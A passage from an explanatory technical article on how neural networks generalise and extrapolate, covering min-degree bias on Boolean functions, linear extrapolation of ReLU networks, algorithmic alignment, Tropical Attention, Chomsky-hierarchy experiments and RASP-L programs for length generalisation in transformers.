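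Abbe and colleagues prove the result in the limit of infinitely many features and then of large d. The proof requires that the right function depend on a fixed number of bits and that σ belong to a class that includes polynomials such as (1 + z)^6.

Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear step, have the same bias for a different reason. If x1 is always +1 in the training data, the term x1 is indistinguishable from a constant there. The constant in the last layer is a single parameter, but the coefficient of x1 is a product of weights, one from each layer. If the constant and the coefficient must sum to 2, and a two-layer network starts with all weights at 0.01, the gradient for the constant is initially about 2. The gradient for each weight in the coefficient is only about 0.02, because it includes the other weight as a factor. The constant therefore reaches 2 while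 the coefficient is still close to zero, which leaves little error to change the coefficient further.

A single-layer linear model has no such difference in speed. If both parameters start at zero, it divides the 2 equally between them. Abbe and colleagues prove the bias for deep networks in which each input has its own chain of weights. They also prove it for two-layer fully connected networks, under a condition on the starting weights. For deeper fully connected networks, the bias is still a conjecture, supported by an experiment on four layers. These proofs do not cover transformers.

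### Parity on longer inputs

The same theory predicts a failure of length generalisation. A +1 leaves a product unchanged, so the number of −1s in a string can stand for its length. Abbe and colleagues consider the parity of k bits and a training set of all strings with at most r −1s, where r is less than k. They prove that the min-degree interpolator has a mean squared error over all strings greater than

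C(k − 1, r)²

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n.

The proof has three steps:

1. Any r + 1 bits in a training string include at least one +1, so the product of their differences from 1 is zero. This makes it possible to replace every product of more than r bits with shorter products. There are as many products of at most r bits as there are training strings, so only one function of degree r or less fits.
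2. For parity, this function can be written in terms of s, the number of −1s in the string, as g = 1 − 2·C(s, 1) + 4·C(s, 2) − … + (−2)^r·C(s, r). When s is at most r, this sum equals (1 − 2)^s = (−1)^s, the right answer.
3. When s is larger, the sum stops too early. The constant term in the Fourier–Walsh expansion of g is C(k − 1, r), with a plus or minus sign, while parity has no constant term. The squared difference between the constants is therefore part of the error.

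In the three-bit example above, the bound is C(2, 1)² = 4 and the actual error is 8. For 15 bits with at most six −1s in training, the bound is about nine million, although a network that always answered 0 would have an error of 1.

These figures are for the exact min-degree interpolator, which a real network may not reach. Abbe and colleagues trained an MLP on 15-bit parity with different limits on the number of −1s in the training inputs. As the limit fell, the network learned less of the full product and more low-degree terms, as the theory predicts.

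### Where the bias weakens

In random-feature models, the preference for low-degree rules depends on the activation function σ. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, a product of three bits is about as hard to produce as a product of four. Abbe and colleagues trained a ReLU random-feature model on x1x2x3 + x1x4x5x6 with x1 always +1. The model dropped x1 from the first term but gave x1x4x5x6 and x4x5x6 equal weight. If σ squares its input, the model no longer favours single bits over pairs.

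MLPs learn mixtures of the right function and its low-degree substitute, and so do mean-field networks, which are very wide two-layer networks with a scaling that lets the first layer adapt. Abbe and colleagues call the right function's share the leakage, α. For XOR, the output on the unseen input (−1, −1) is

α · 1 + (1 − α) · (−3) = 4α − 3

so the sign is right only if α exceeds 3/4. Larger learning rates increased the leakage of an MLP, but it stayed below 1/2 at every rate at which training worked. The network was therefore still wrong about the unseen input.

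The bias can also weaken when nearly all the bits matter. On the parity of four bits with one of them frozen, the transformer almost learned the right function when the input contained no other bits, but it learned the low-degree substitute when a few irrelevant bits were added. On the parity of two bits, however, the bias was strong even with few irrelevant bits.

Causal masks, which most language models use to let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, have a less regular effect. Abbe and colleagues added one to their transformer, removed its position information and trained it on the parity of two bits out of 16, with one of them frozen. Six of the eight placements they tried still gave low leakage. When the two bits were the first two in the string, the leakage was 0.55 with the first bit frozen and −0.02 with the second frozen. Restoring the position information reduced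 the 0.55 to 0.17. Even with a leakage of 0.55, the output on unseen strings is only −0.1 times the unfrozen bit, while the correct answer is −1 times that bit.

### Integers and longer inputs

The bias is less reliable for inputs that are not bits. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) proves that random-feature models learn a function of minimal degree on any real inputs if the random weights are very small and the activation function σ is a polynomial with no missing terms. With weights of the usual size, it proves the same for inputs encoded as roots of unity, which are complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle. The simplest case is +1 and −1.

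Ordinary integers can break the pattern. Pushkin and colleagues trained a transformer to multiply two numbers from {−1, 0, 1}, with at least one of them always equal to 1. The simplest fitting function is again x1 + x2 − 1, but at one learning rate the transformer came close to a function of degree 4:

g(x) = (x1 + x2 − x1² − x2² + x1x2 + x1²x2²)/2

The higher degree brought the answers closer to the right ones. On the unseen pair (0, 0), the higher-degree function gives the right answer, 0, while x1 + x2 − 1 gives −1. On (−1, −1), where the right answer is 1, the higher-degree function gives −1 and x1 + x2 − 1 gives −3. At a learning rate ten times smaller, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps. In another task with integers, the transformer did learn the function of minimal degree.

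In *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied generalisation to longer inputs and found that the architecture can change which functions count as low-degree. In their setting, only the first n bits vary in training and the later bits stay at +1. The ordinary min-degree interpolator drops the later bits from every term, so it is right on longer inputs only if the answer does not depend on those bits.

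Suppose the right function is x1 + x2 and x2 is always +1 in training. A model with a separate coefficient for each bit can fit the data with x1 + 1, which is wrong when x2 is −1. If the model's only terms are a constant and the sum s = x1 + x2, it has to learn s, which is right everywhere. Chen and colleagues generalise this by proving that random-feature models which first project their inputs onto chosen directions learn the min-degree interpolator relative to the terms their design provides.

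A similar result holds for a simplified form of attention whose weights depend only on position. If each position has its own learned parameters, the weights between positions beyond the training length end up at zero. If the weights depend only on the distance between positions, what the model learns about positions 1 and 3 also applies to positions 11 and 13. Such a model generalises if and only if every distance the task needs appeared in training.

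### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to train on some of the missing inputs, though those inputs are then no longer unseen. A single example of XOR on (−1, −1) rules out x1 + x2 − 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why a small share of long examples in training can greatly improve results on long inputs.

Abbe and colleagues also found a use for the bias when all inputs are available. Their Degree-Curriculum trains a network first on strings with few −1s and adds strings with more of them whenever the training loss falls below a threshold. For the parity of three bits, the min-degree interpolators at successive stages are

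x1 + x2 + x3 − 2
x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 − x1 − x2 − x3 + 1
x1x2x3

The first stage identifies the bits that matter, and each later stage needs products only one bit longer than the stage before. An MLP with ordinary training failed to learn the parity of 30 bits even with 100,000 examples, but the same network learned it with the curriculum. The curriculum makes training more efficient but does not solve extrapolation, because its last stage includes strings with any number of −1s.

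Another remedy is to add a preference for symmetry to the loss. Abbe and colleagues returned to the third function in the 15-bit experiments and penalised the transformer whenever shuffling the bits of a random string changed its output:

penalty = E [ (g(x) − g(shuffled x))² ]

Here g is the function the network computes. The random strings include unseen ones, so training now affects the network's outputs on them without revealing the right answers. The error fell from 8.14 to 0.95, and the network mostly recovered the missing term x1x2x3. An exact min-degree interpolator would have a mean squared error of 8 over all strings. The penalty favours functions that stay the same under every shuffle, whereas the right function stays the same only under rotations and reversals. This mismatch may explain part of the remaining error. The method also requires a designer who knows that symmetry is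 likely to help.

### Degree, sensitivity and short descriptions

Low degree is only one possible meaning of simplicity. The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of single bits whose flipping would change the answer. For functions with values +1 and −1, the average sensitivity is closely related to the degree profile:

average sensitivity = Σ_T (number of bits in T) · c(T)²

The average sensitivity of majority is 1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.5, and that of the parity of n bits is n, the highest possible value. In all three small examples above, the signs of the min-degree interpolator give the function with the lowest average sensitivity among all ±1-valued functions that fit the data.

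*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. With random parameters, transformers favoured low-sensitivity functions more strongly than LSTMs did. Both learned low-sensitivity functions first during training, but transformers ended with less sensitive functions than LSTMs. On functions that depended on only a few of the input bits, transformers generalised almost perfectly even when some training answers were wrong, while LSTMs overfitted.

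*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that when the input bits are noisy, LSTMs generally fail to learn Boolean functions and transformers learn only some of them. It attributes the transformers' failures to their bias towards low sensitivity. Highly sensitive functions can be hard to learn even when training and test inputs have the same distribution. Abbe and colleagues proved in 2022 that a noisy form of gradient descent cannot learn them efficiently in fully connected networks, under conditions that prevent the starting weights from encoding the answer.

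Another measure is entropy, which is low when a Boolean function gives the same answer to most inputs. According to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), simple networks with random weights tend to compute low-entropy functions before training, and in the limit of infinite width this tendency grows with the number of ReLU layers.

A function can have a short description and still be complex by all of these measures. "Multiply all the bits" describes the parity of 30 bits completely, but this function has the highest possible degree and sensitivity, and it gives +1 and −1 equally often. In the one-bit PVR example, the right rule takes the parity of whichever window the pointer selects. The low-degree substitute uses x3 for one window and x3x4 for the other, so it needs a different rule for each. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a preference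 for short descriptions or symmetry would often suit reasoning tasks better than gradient descent's preference for low degree.

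## How the architecture determines extrapolation

When the inputs are real numbers rather than bits, a network's architecture can determine the general shape of its outputs far from the training data. The output of an MLP with ReLU units, for example, eventually follows a straight line, whatever curve the network learned in training. Other architectures have their own characteristic behaviour, which helps explain why a network extrapolates on one logical task and fails on another.

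### Straight lines outside the data

A ReLU unit with a single input x computes max(0, wx + b). Its output is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a sloping straight line on the other. A network with one hidden layer adds up many such units:

f(x) = c + Σ_i a_i · max(0, w_i·x + b_i)

The function f is a chain of straight pieces that can bend only where a unit switches on or off. Beyond the last of these points, f continues as a straight line.

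Suppose a network trained on x² between 0 and 3 has learned

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

This function is exactly right at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its error between those points is at most 0.25. From x = 2 onwards, all three units are on and the function is 5x − 6.

| x | x² | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 494 |

More units would reduce the error between 0 and 3 but would hardly help beyond 3. If all the bends lie inside the interval, the best possible last piece is close to the tangent at 3, 6x − 9, which gives 591 at x = 100.

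A network could follow the curve further by placing some bends outside the training range. However, a unit that bends there is either off or linear on every training example, so training does not push the bend towards the right place. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that bends far from the data have little effect. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting where the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Along any ray from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant, and it comes within ε of that constant at a distance of order 1/ε.

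A rough argument shows where such a rate can come from. At distance t, a unit with weights w and constant b receives the input t(w·v) + b. The unit's bend can still lie ahead only if w·v is smaller in magnitude than b/t. With random weights, the share of units meeting this condition shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, with different learning rates and batch sizes. Outside the training range, the networks' predictions were nearly linear, and straight-line fits to them always had an R² above 0.99. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of absolute values, |x1| + … + |xd|, which has a bend at the origin but is linear along every ray from it.

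Adding two numbers is a linear task if the network receives the numbers themselves rather than their digits. Even then, the training data must cover enough directions from the origin. If all the training numbers are positive, a + b and |a| + |b| fit the data equally well, and ReLU units can represent both. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the same idealised setting, a two-layer network learns a linear function such as a + b everywhere if the training region extends in every direction from the origin and contains enough examples. The four examples (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) would be enough for addition. Pairs of numbers between 500 and 1500, the training range of the 2022 addition experiment, cover only about 53 of the 360 degrees around the origin. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, errors on linear functions were much larger when the training data left out some directions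 or held one input constant.

The activation function affects what a network can extrapolate. Networks whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well with two layers but badly with four, because each extra layer squares the result again and so raises the degree of the polynomial. Networks whose units use the S-shaped function tanh extrapolated tanh if the training range was wide enough, but did not extrapolate other functions well.

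### Algorithmic alignment

Graph neural networks contain MLPs, yet some of them work on much larger graphs than those they trained on, even for tasks that are far from linear. Xu and colleagues explain this by algorithmic alignment, which means that the network's structure matches the steps of an algorithm, so each part has only a simple function to learn. They argue that for the network to extrapolate, this function should be linear or nearly so, and the architecture or input encoding should supply the rest.

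Their main example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. At every step, each node u looks at its neighbours v and updates its distance from the start:

new distance of u = min over v of (distance of v + length of the edge from v to u)

Suppose u has two neighbours. One has distance 3 and is joined to u by an edge of length 4, and the other has distance 5 and is joined by an edge of length 1. The candidate distances for u are 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 1 = 6, so its new distance is the smaller, 6.

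A graph network applies the same MLP to each neighbour and then combines the results. If it finds shortest paths by taking the minimum of these results, the MLP only has to learn to add the neighbour's distance to the edge length, which is a linear function. If the candidate distances are 7 and 6, multiplying all the edge lengths by ten makes them 70 and 60, and a network that has learned the sum outputs 60, which is correct.

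Many graph networks add the results instead. If the MLP learned distance plus edge length, candidates of 7 and 6 would then add up to 13, so the MLPs have to compute the minimum. One way is to turn each candidate c into e^(−5c), add these values, and have the next MLP take the logarithm and divide by −5. For 7 and 6 this gives about 5.999. ReLU networks can approximate the exponential and logarithm within the training range, but outside it they continue in straight lines and the method fails.

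Xu and colleagues tested the idea on graphs with new sizes, shapes, edge lengths and node features. Networks that took minima extrapolated better on shortest paths than networks that added. Networks that took maxima also extrapolated better than those that added when finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has. The difference was smaller on graphs like those in training, where an MLP can approximate the missing operation.

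The training graphs also had to vary. On the neighbour-counting task, errors were higher after training on cycles, or on graphs where every node has four neighbours, because every training graph then has the same right answer. On shortest paths, errors were lowest when the training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense.

A designer can also put the non-linear step into the input. Xu and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the motion of bodies under gravity, whose pull depends non-linearly on mass and distance. The network extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances when it received only masses, positions and velocities, and better when each edge also carried the term m·(x_v − x_u)/|x_v − x_u|³, where m is the mass of the body at v and the x are positions. This term is computed from inputs the network already had, but it leaves the MLPs a linear function to learn.

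The drawback of alignment is that someone must know, or search for, the right operation. A designer who builds a minimum into a network has already supplied part of the shortest-path algorithm.

### Neural arithmetic units

Taking logarithms makes multiplication linear too, because log(ab) = log a + log b. The neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU), which Trask and colleagues proposed in 2018, has one path that adds its inputs and another that adds their logarithms and exponentiates the sum. A learned gate mixes the two. The design pushes the weights towards −1, 0 and 1, so that the multiplying path can compute products and quotients of any size.

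Getting the weights close enough to those values is difficult. A weight of 0.9 in place of 1 turns the input 2 into 2^0.9, or about 1.87, a small error in training. The same weight turns 1,000 into about 501. When a weight is negative, inputs near zero produce very large outputs and gradients, which can make training unstable. The logarithm is also defined only for positive inputs, so the original unit uses absolute values and loses the sign of the product.

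In 2020, Madsen and Johansen replaced the two paths of the neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU) with separate units for addition and multiplication. Their multiplication unit multiplies factors of the form wx + 1 − w, where x is an input and w is its weight. Each factor equals x when w is 1, and equals 1 when w is 0, so that input has no effect on the product. This avoids logarithms and preserves the signs of the inputs, but the designer has to choose which operation to use in each part of the network.

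### Why attention blurs

The transformer's attention has a non-linear operation of its own, softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of position j is

exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

where s_j is its score and τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. Every position gets some weight, however low its score. Suppose one position scores 5 points more than each of the others and τ is 1. With n positions, its weight is e^5/(e^5 + n − 1):

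| Positions | Weight of the best position |
|---|---|
| 8 | 95.5% |
| 64 | 70.2% |
| 1,024 | 12.7% |

At length 8, the attention output is almost exactly the information at the best-scoring position, but at length 1,024 it is mostly an average of the other positions. Researchers call this dispersion. The gap between the best score and the others would have to grow with the logarithm of the length to prevent it. Hashemi and colleagues note that the gap often shrinks instead, because a longer list is more likely to contain another score close to the best one. Lowering the softmax temperature delays dispersion to longer lengths, but it also makes the gradients larger and training less stable.

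Their Tropical Attention replaces the weighted average with a maximum. The name comes from tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which the "sum" of two numbers is the larger of them and their "product" is their ordinary sum. Algorithms such as Bellman–Ford consist of these two operations, with minima in place of maxima. The mechanism works in five steps:

1. It takes the logarithm of the positive part of each input and subtracts a learned offset.
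2. It computes a query, a key and a value for each position by matrix multiplication, with additions in place of multiplications and maxima in place of sums.
3. It subtracts each key from the query, coordinate by coordinate, and takes the gap between the largest and smallest differences as a distance. For the query (2, 5) and the key (1, 3), the differences are 1 and 2, so the distance is 1. The score is the distance with a minus sign.
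4. For each coordinate of the value, it outputs the largest total of score and value over all positions.
5. An exponential converts the result back to an ordinary number.

If the best position has a total of 6 and no other exceeds 4, the fourth step outputs 6, whether there are seven other positions or a thousand. A longer input changes the output only if it contains a higher total.

Hashemi and colleagues prove that a network of this kind can carry out any algorithm that repeats such updates a fixed number of times on a fixed graph. Their construction uses one layer per step and one attention head (a separate attention operation) per node. They show that suitable parameters exist for each graph, but not that training finds them or that a single network works for graphs of every size.

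All the networks in the experiments had one layer, two heads and the same width. They trained on inputs of length 8, and the length test used inputs of length 64, or 16 for graphs. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, which reflect both missed and false answers. The scores are listed in order for standard attention, an adaptive version that adjusts the temperature to the input, and Tropical Attention.

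| Task | Longer inputs | Larger values | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 45 / 49 / 95 | 21 / 21 / 34 | 92 / 93 / 98 |
| k-th smallest number | 3 / 17 / 68 | 0 / 0 / 44 | 18 / 22 / 50 |
| Connected nodes | 40 / 52 / 71 | 82 / 65 / 85 | 22 / 31 / 25 |
| Subset with a given sum | 18 / 30 / 80 | 30 / 38 / 72 | 2 / 3 / 85 |
| Three numbers with a given sum | 81 / 80 / 82 | 28 / 30 / 25 | 60 / 62 / 66 |

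In six other tasks, the answer was a number. Over all eleven tasks and three tests, Tropical Attention did best in 29 of 33 comparisons. Because the networks differed only in their attention, this is good evidence that the softmax was part of the problem. The networks with Tropical Attention were still often wrong. On bin packing, which involves predicting how many containers a set of items fills, the mean squared error on longer inputs fell from 136.5 to 95.4, still a typical error of almost ten containers.

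The results on changed inputs are harder to interpret. Hashemi and colleagues altered the inputs at random instead of searching for the most harmful changes, although they call the altered inputs adversarial. According to their descriptions of the data, they also computed the reference answers from the unaltered inputs, so the test may have marked correct solutions of the altered problems as wrong.

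### Memory and the Chomsky hierarchy

Some tasks need a kind of memory that an architecture lacks. The Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, classifies formal languages by the simplest machine that can recognise them. At the lowest level, a machine needs only a fixed number of internal states. Parity, for example, needs two, one for even and one for odd. The next level adds a stack, a pile of symbols from which the machine can access only the top one. Machines at higher levels have a tape they can move along, reading and writing at any position.

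In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models to test whether this classification predicts length generalisation. Their 15 tasks fell into three levels according to the kind of memory they require. They compared a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM and a transformer with two RNNs that had extra memory, one a stack and the other a tape. Every operation on this memory was a weighted mixture of moves such as push and pop, so the networks could be trained by gradient descent.

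Delétang and colleagues trained the networks on continually generated strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The table shows the percentage of correct output symbols for the best run across ten seeds and several settings. Guessing gives 50 per cent on most tasks and 20 per cent on a few. Delétang and colleagues count 90 per cent or more as success.

| Memory | Task | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
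|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | First and last symbol equal | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| States | Arithmetic modulo 5 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 | 100 | 100 |
| States | Parity | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| States | Position on a ring of five | 100 | 100 | 61.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Stack | Carry out stack commands | 56.0 | 59.1 | 57.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Stack | Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
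| Stack | Arithmetic modulo 5 with brackets | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Stack | Solve an equation modulo 5 | 51.0 | 67.8 | 25.7 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| Tape | Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Tape | Find a missing symbol in a doubled string | 52.3 | 54.3 | 56.4 | 55.2 | 100 |
| Tape | Odd positions first, then even | 51.0 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 100 |
| Tape | Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
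| Tape | Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Tape | Square root, rounded down | 54.3 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Tape | Sort symbols of five kinds | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

The recurrent networks mostly follow the Chomsky hierarchy. A stack returns symbols in reverse order, so the Stack-RNN could reverse a string but not repeat it. Sorting is an exception because LSTMs can count, and the task needs only five counters, one for each kind of symbol.

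Binary addition is at the highest level because one number arrives completely before the other, so the network has to combine digits that are far apart. If the digits arrived in pairs, starting with the units, a machine would have to store only the carry, and two states would be enough. The memory needed for the same sum can therefore depend on the format of the input.

The transformer does not fit the hierarchy, since it fails on parity but succeeds at sorting. Delétang and colleagues attribute many of its failures to position information, which takes on new values in longer strings. Averaging also makes counting difficult. Attention that spreads evenly over a string gives the proportion of 1s rather than their number, so one extra 1 changes the result by 1/40 at length 40 but only 1/500 at length 500.

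More training did not remove these limits. Every network trained for a million steps, each on a batch of 128 new examples, and most of the networks that failed to extrapolate still fitted the training lengths well. A separate set of 6,750 runs varied the number of layers and the length of training. Delétang and colleagues concluded that a transformer would not move up the hierarchy even if it were much larger and had much more data, but added that other training methods might find parameters that work.

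The right memory was not always enough for extrapolation. The table shows the best runs, and the averages over seeds were often much lower. The Tape-RNN averaged 74.3 per cent on binary addition, and the transformer 35.7 per cent on sorting. Training lengths also mattered. A Stack-RNN trained only on strings of fewer than ten symbols did not learn to reverse longer ones. The comparison also slightly favours the Tape-RNN, because only it could receive extra blank steps for working on its tape before answering.

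The form of the memory update also matters. State-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, update their memory h by a linear rule, h_new = a·h + b, where a and b may depend on the current symbol. A single number h is enough to track parity at any length if a is −1 for every 1 in the string and +1 for every 0. Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, keeps a between 0 and 1, so it cannot use this solution.

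### Applying a known operator in a new place

Short inputs can also test generalisation if they combine familiar parts in new ways. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained networks to find true-or-false values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. For "not a, and (b or c)", one right answer is a false and b true. The formulas had up to five variables and 35 symbols, and the training set contained 800,000 of them. All the networks produced their answers with the same kind of transformer decoder but processed the formula in different ways.

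| How the network reads the formula | New formulas, correct | Longer formulas, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, positions numbered in order | 94.05% | 66.17% |
| Transformer, positions in the formula's tree | 91.03% | 77.37% |
| Graph network | 86.98% | 72.30% |
| LSTM | 89.66% | 74.72% |

The transformer with ordinary positions did best on formulas like those in training and worst on longer ones. The training data also affected how well models generalised. In an earlier version of the data, the right-hand part of a formula was usually longer than the left. A transformer trained on it solved 94.5 per cent of similar formulas but only 56.6 per cent of their mirror images, although swapping the two sides never changes the meaning. When Langedijk and colleagues swapped half of the sides at random before training, accuracy on the mirror images rose to 94.6 per cent.

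They then removed one pattern at a time from the training data, such as "not" applied to an "or". Where possible, they rewrote the affected formulas in an equivalent form, so "not (a or b)" became "(not a) and (not b)". The training data still contained both operators, but never in that combination.

Transformers handled four of the seven missing patterns well. For example, they could negate a variable that was never negated in training. But they failed when the missing pattern was "not" applied to "and", "or" or "exclusive or". The transformer with ordinary positions often answered as if the "not" were absent, which suggests that it had learned negation separately for each operator.

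Tree positions, the graph network and the LSTM all improved on this in some cases, and the LSTM did best on negated "exclusive or". None of them could solve even "not (a or b)" after training without negated "or". Only one of the four combinations of a and b satisfies that formula, while three satisfy "not (a and b)", so some of the success with negated "and" may be due to lucky guesses.

### How far architecture predicts extrapolation

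The evidence suggests that we can use an architecture's operations and memory to predict failure to extrapolate more reliably than success. A ReLU network will not follow x² far beyond its training data, and a plain RNN did not learn to reverse long strings in any run. But networks with a suitable architecture also failed with some seeds or when the training data lacked variety.

These networks were small and trained from scratch on one task, so the results may not apply to large language models. The transformers of Delétang and colleagues had five layers, and those of Langedijk and colleagues had about 1.8 million parameters. Mohsenvand found that large language models can now add very long numbers almost without error.

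But those models had room to write out their working, and a model that can reread its own text has something like a tape. When Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer, accuracy fell as the numbers grew. On this reading, large models succeed partly because they have better memory, which fits the claim. However, they have also seen far more varied data, and the results on mirrored formulas show that this alone can make a large difference.

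Telling the two explanations apart would require training large models with and without particular patterns in their training data. Langedijk and colleagues consider this too expensive, because their method requires training a new model for each missing pattern. They suggest looking for small networks that work internally like a large model on the same task, and using them to predict where the large model will fail.

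## Which rules transformers carry over to longer inputs

Transformers trained on short inputs can handle much longer ones on some tasks but fail on slightly longer ones on others. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found both outcomes in networks they trained from scratch on one task at a time. A transformer trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers did so almost perfectly in sequences of 100. Transformers trained to name the most frequent symbol in lists of up to 10 symbols had a median accuracy of 50 per cent on lists of 60. But on addition and parity, the networks did no better than chance on inputs only five symbols longer than those in training.

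Network size and the amount of data do not explain the difference. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers, but none could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers allowed some generalisation to 60 digits, but beyond a certain point more examples made little difference.

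### Short programs and the RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues propose that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if the task has a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language modelled on the transformer's operations. Some instructions change each symbol separately, as the transformer's MLPs do. Others let each position select earlier positions that meet a condition and combine their contents, as attention does. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each line of a program needs at most one layer.

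RASP-L is a restricted version of an earlier language, RASP, which allowed any arithmetic on position numbers, such as halving one to find the middle of the input. RASP-L programs can only compare two positions or move one step forward or back, because a network that has learned to halve positions up to 20 may not be able to halve 50.

The conjecture has three conditions:

1. One transformer with a single set of weights can do the task at every length.
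2. The solution has a short RASP-L program.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

Copying a string illustrates the second condition. Suppose the input is *a c d b*, with no symbol repeated, and the network has written *a c*. It can find *c* in the input and write the symbol that follows, *d*. This method has a short program and works at any length. Networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, all different, copied strings of 50 perfectly. But if the input is *a b a a b*, an *a* may be followed by *b* or by another *a*, so the network has to keep track of its position in the input. RASP-L has no simple way to do this, and networks trained on strings with only two kinds of symbol failed on longer ones.

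The counting task illustrates the third condition. If all the training sequences have the same length, a network can fit them equally well by stopping after that many numbers or by stopping at the number given in the question. Networks trained on such data did not generalise at all.

The function with the simplest RASP-L program is not always the one with the lowest degree. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether 20 bits were all 1. Half of the training strings contained only 1s, and the other half had a single 0 among the first 15 bits. The min-degree interpolator ignores the last five bits because they never vary in training, so it gives the wrong answer when the only 0 is among them. The transformer was right on every such test string. A one-line program can solve the task by looking for a 0 anywhere, and ignoring the last five bits would make it more complicated.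 Zhou, Bradley and colleagues note that this does not contradict the results of Abbe and colleagues, since neither theory is meant to cover every setting.

The conjecture does not predict how far a network will generalise, and finding the shortest program for a task is probably infeasible. RASP-L also lacks a complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may exist without being easy for training to find, because a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together.

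### A counting program for brackets

C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is a related language with exact definitions. A C-RASP program is a list of lines, and each line has a value at every position in the string. A line can check which symbol is at a position, combine earlier lines with "and" or "not", or count the positions so far at which an earlier line is true. It can also add, subtract and compare counts. The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position.

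Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues give a program for balanced brackets with at most four open at once. In words, with "opened" and "closed" for the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far, it is:

1. opened − closed ≥ 0
2. opened − closed ≤ 4
3. lines 1 and 2 are both true
4. line 3 has been true at every position so far
5. opened = closed
6. lines 4 and 5 are both true

Line 1 is false if a bracket closes before it has opened, and line 2 is false if more than four are open. Line 3 combines the two checks. Line 4 is needed because a string can break a rule in the middle and look correct again by the end. Line 5 checks that no bracket remains open, and line 6 gives the answer. The table traces the program on the string `())(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not balanced.

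| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened − closed | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Line 3 | true | true | false | true |
| Line 4 | true | true | false | false |
| Line 5 | false | true | false | true |
| Line 6 | false | true | false | false |

The same six lines work for a string of any length. The program has depth two, meaning that some of its counts depend on other counts. For example, line 4 is true when the number of positions that break line 3 is zero.

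A transformer can make these comparisons even though evenly spread attention gives only each symbol's share of the input, not its count. The shares of opening and closing brackets have the same denominator, so comparing them gives the same result as comparing the counts. To compare with a constant such as 4, the network can use a marker that occurs once, at the start of every input. The marker's share is 1/n after n symbols, so four times that share corresponds to a count of 4.

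### Why parity has no program

Parity requires a program to tell odd counts from even ones, which comparisons do poorly. On strings of length n that end in 0, the answer of a program that does not nest its counts depends only on the number of ones. As that number rises, an inequality such as "more ones than zeros" can switch between true and false at most once, and an equality at most twice. A program with m comparisons can therefore change its answer at most 2m times. Parity changes with each additional one, for a total of n − 1 changes, so the program must get some of these strings wrong when n is greater than 2m + 1.

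Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that nested counts do not help with parity, the task of telling whether a string has an even number of ones. Some kinds of information about position don't help either, such as a label that alternates between "odd" and "even" or the symbol a fixed distance back. The alternating label at the last position shows whether the string's length is even, but not whether the number of ones is even, because ones can occur anywhere. Parity is easier if the network writes out a running result after each bit, since each step then needs only the previous result and one new bit.

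### From programs to learning

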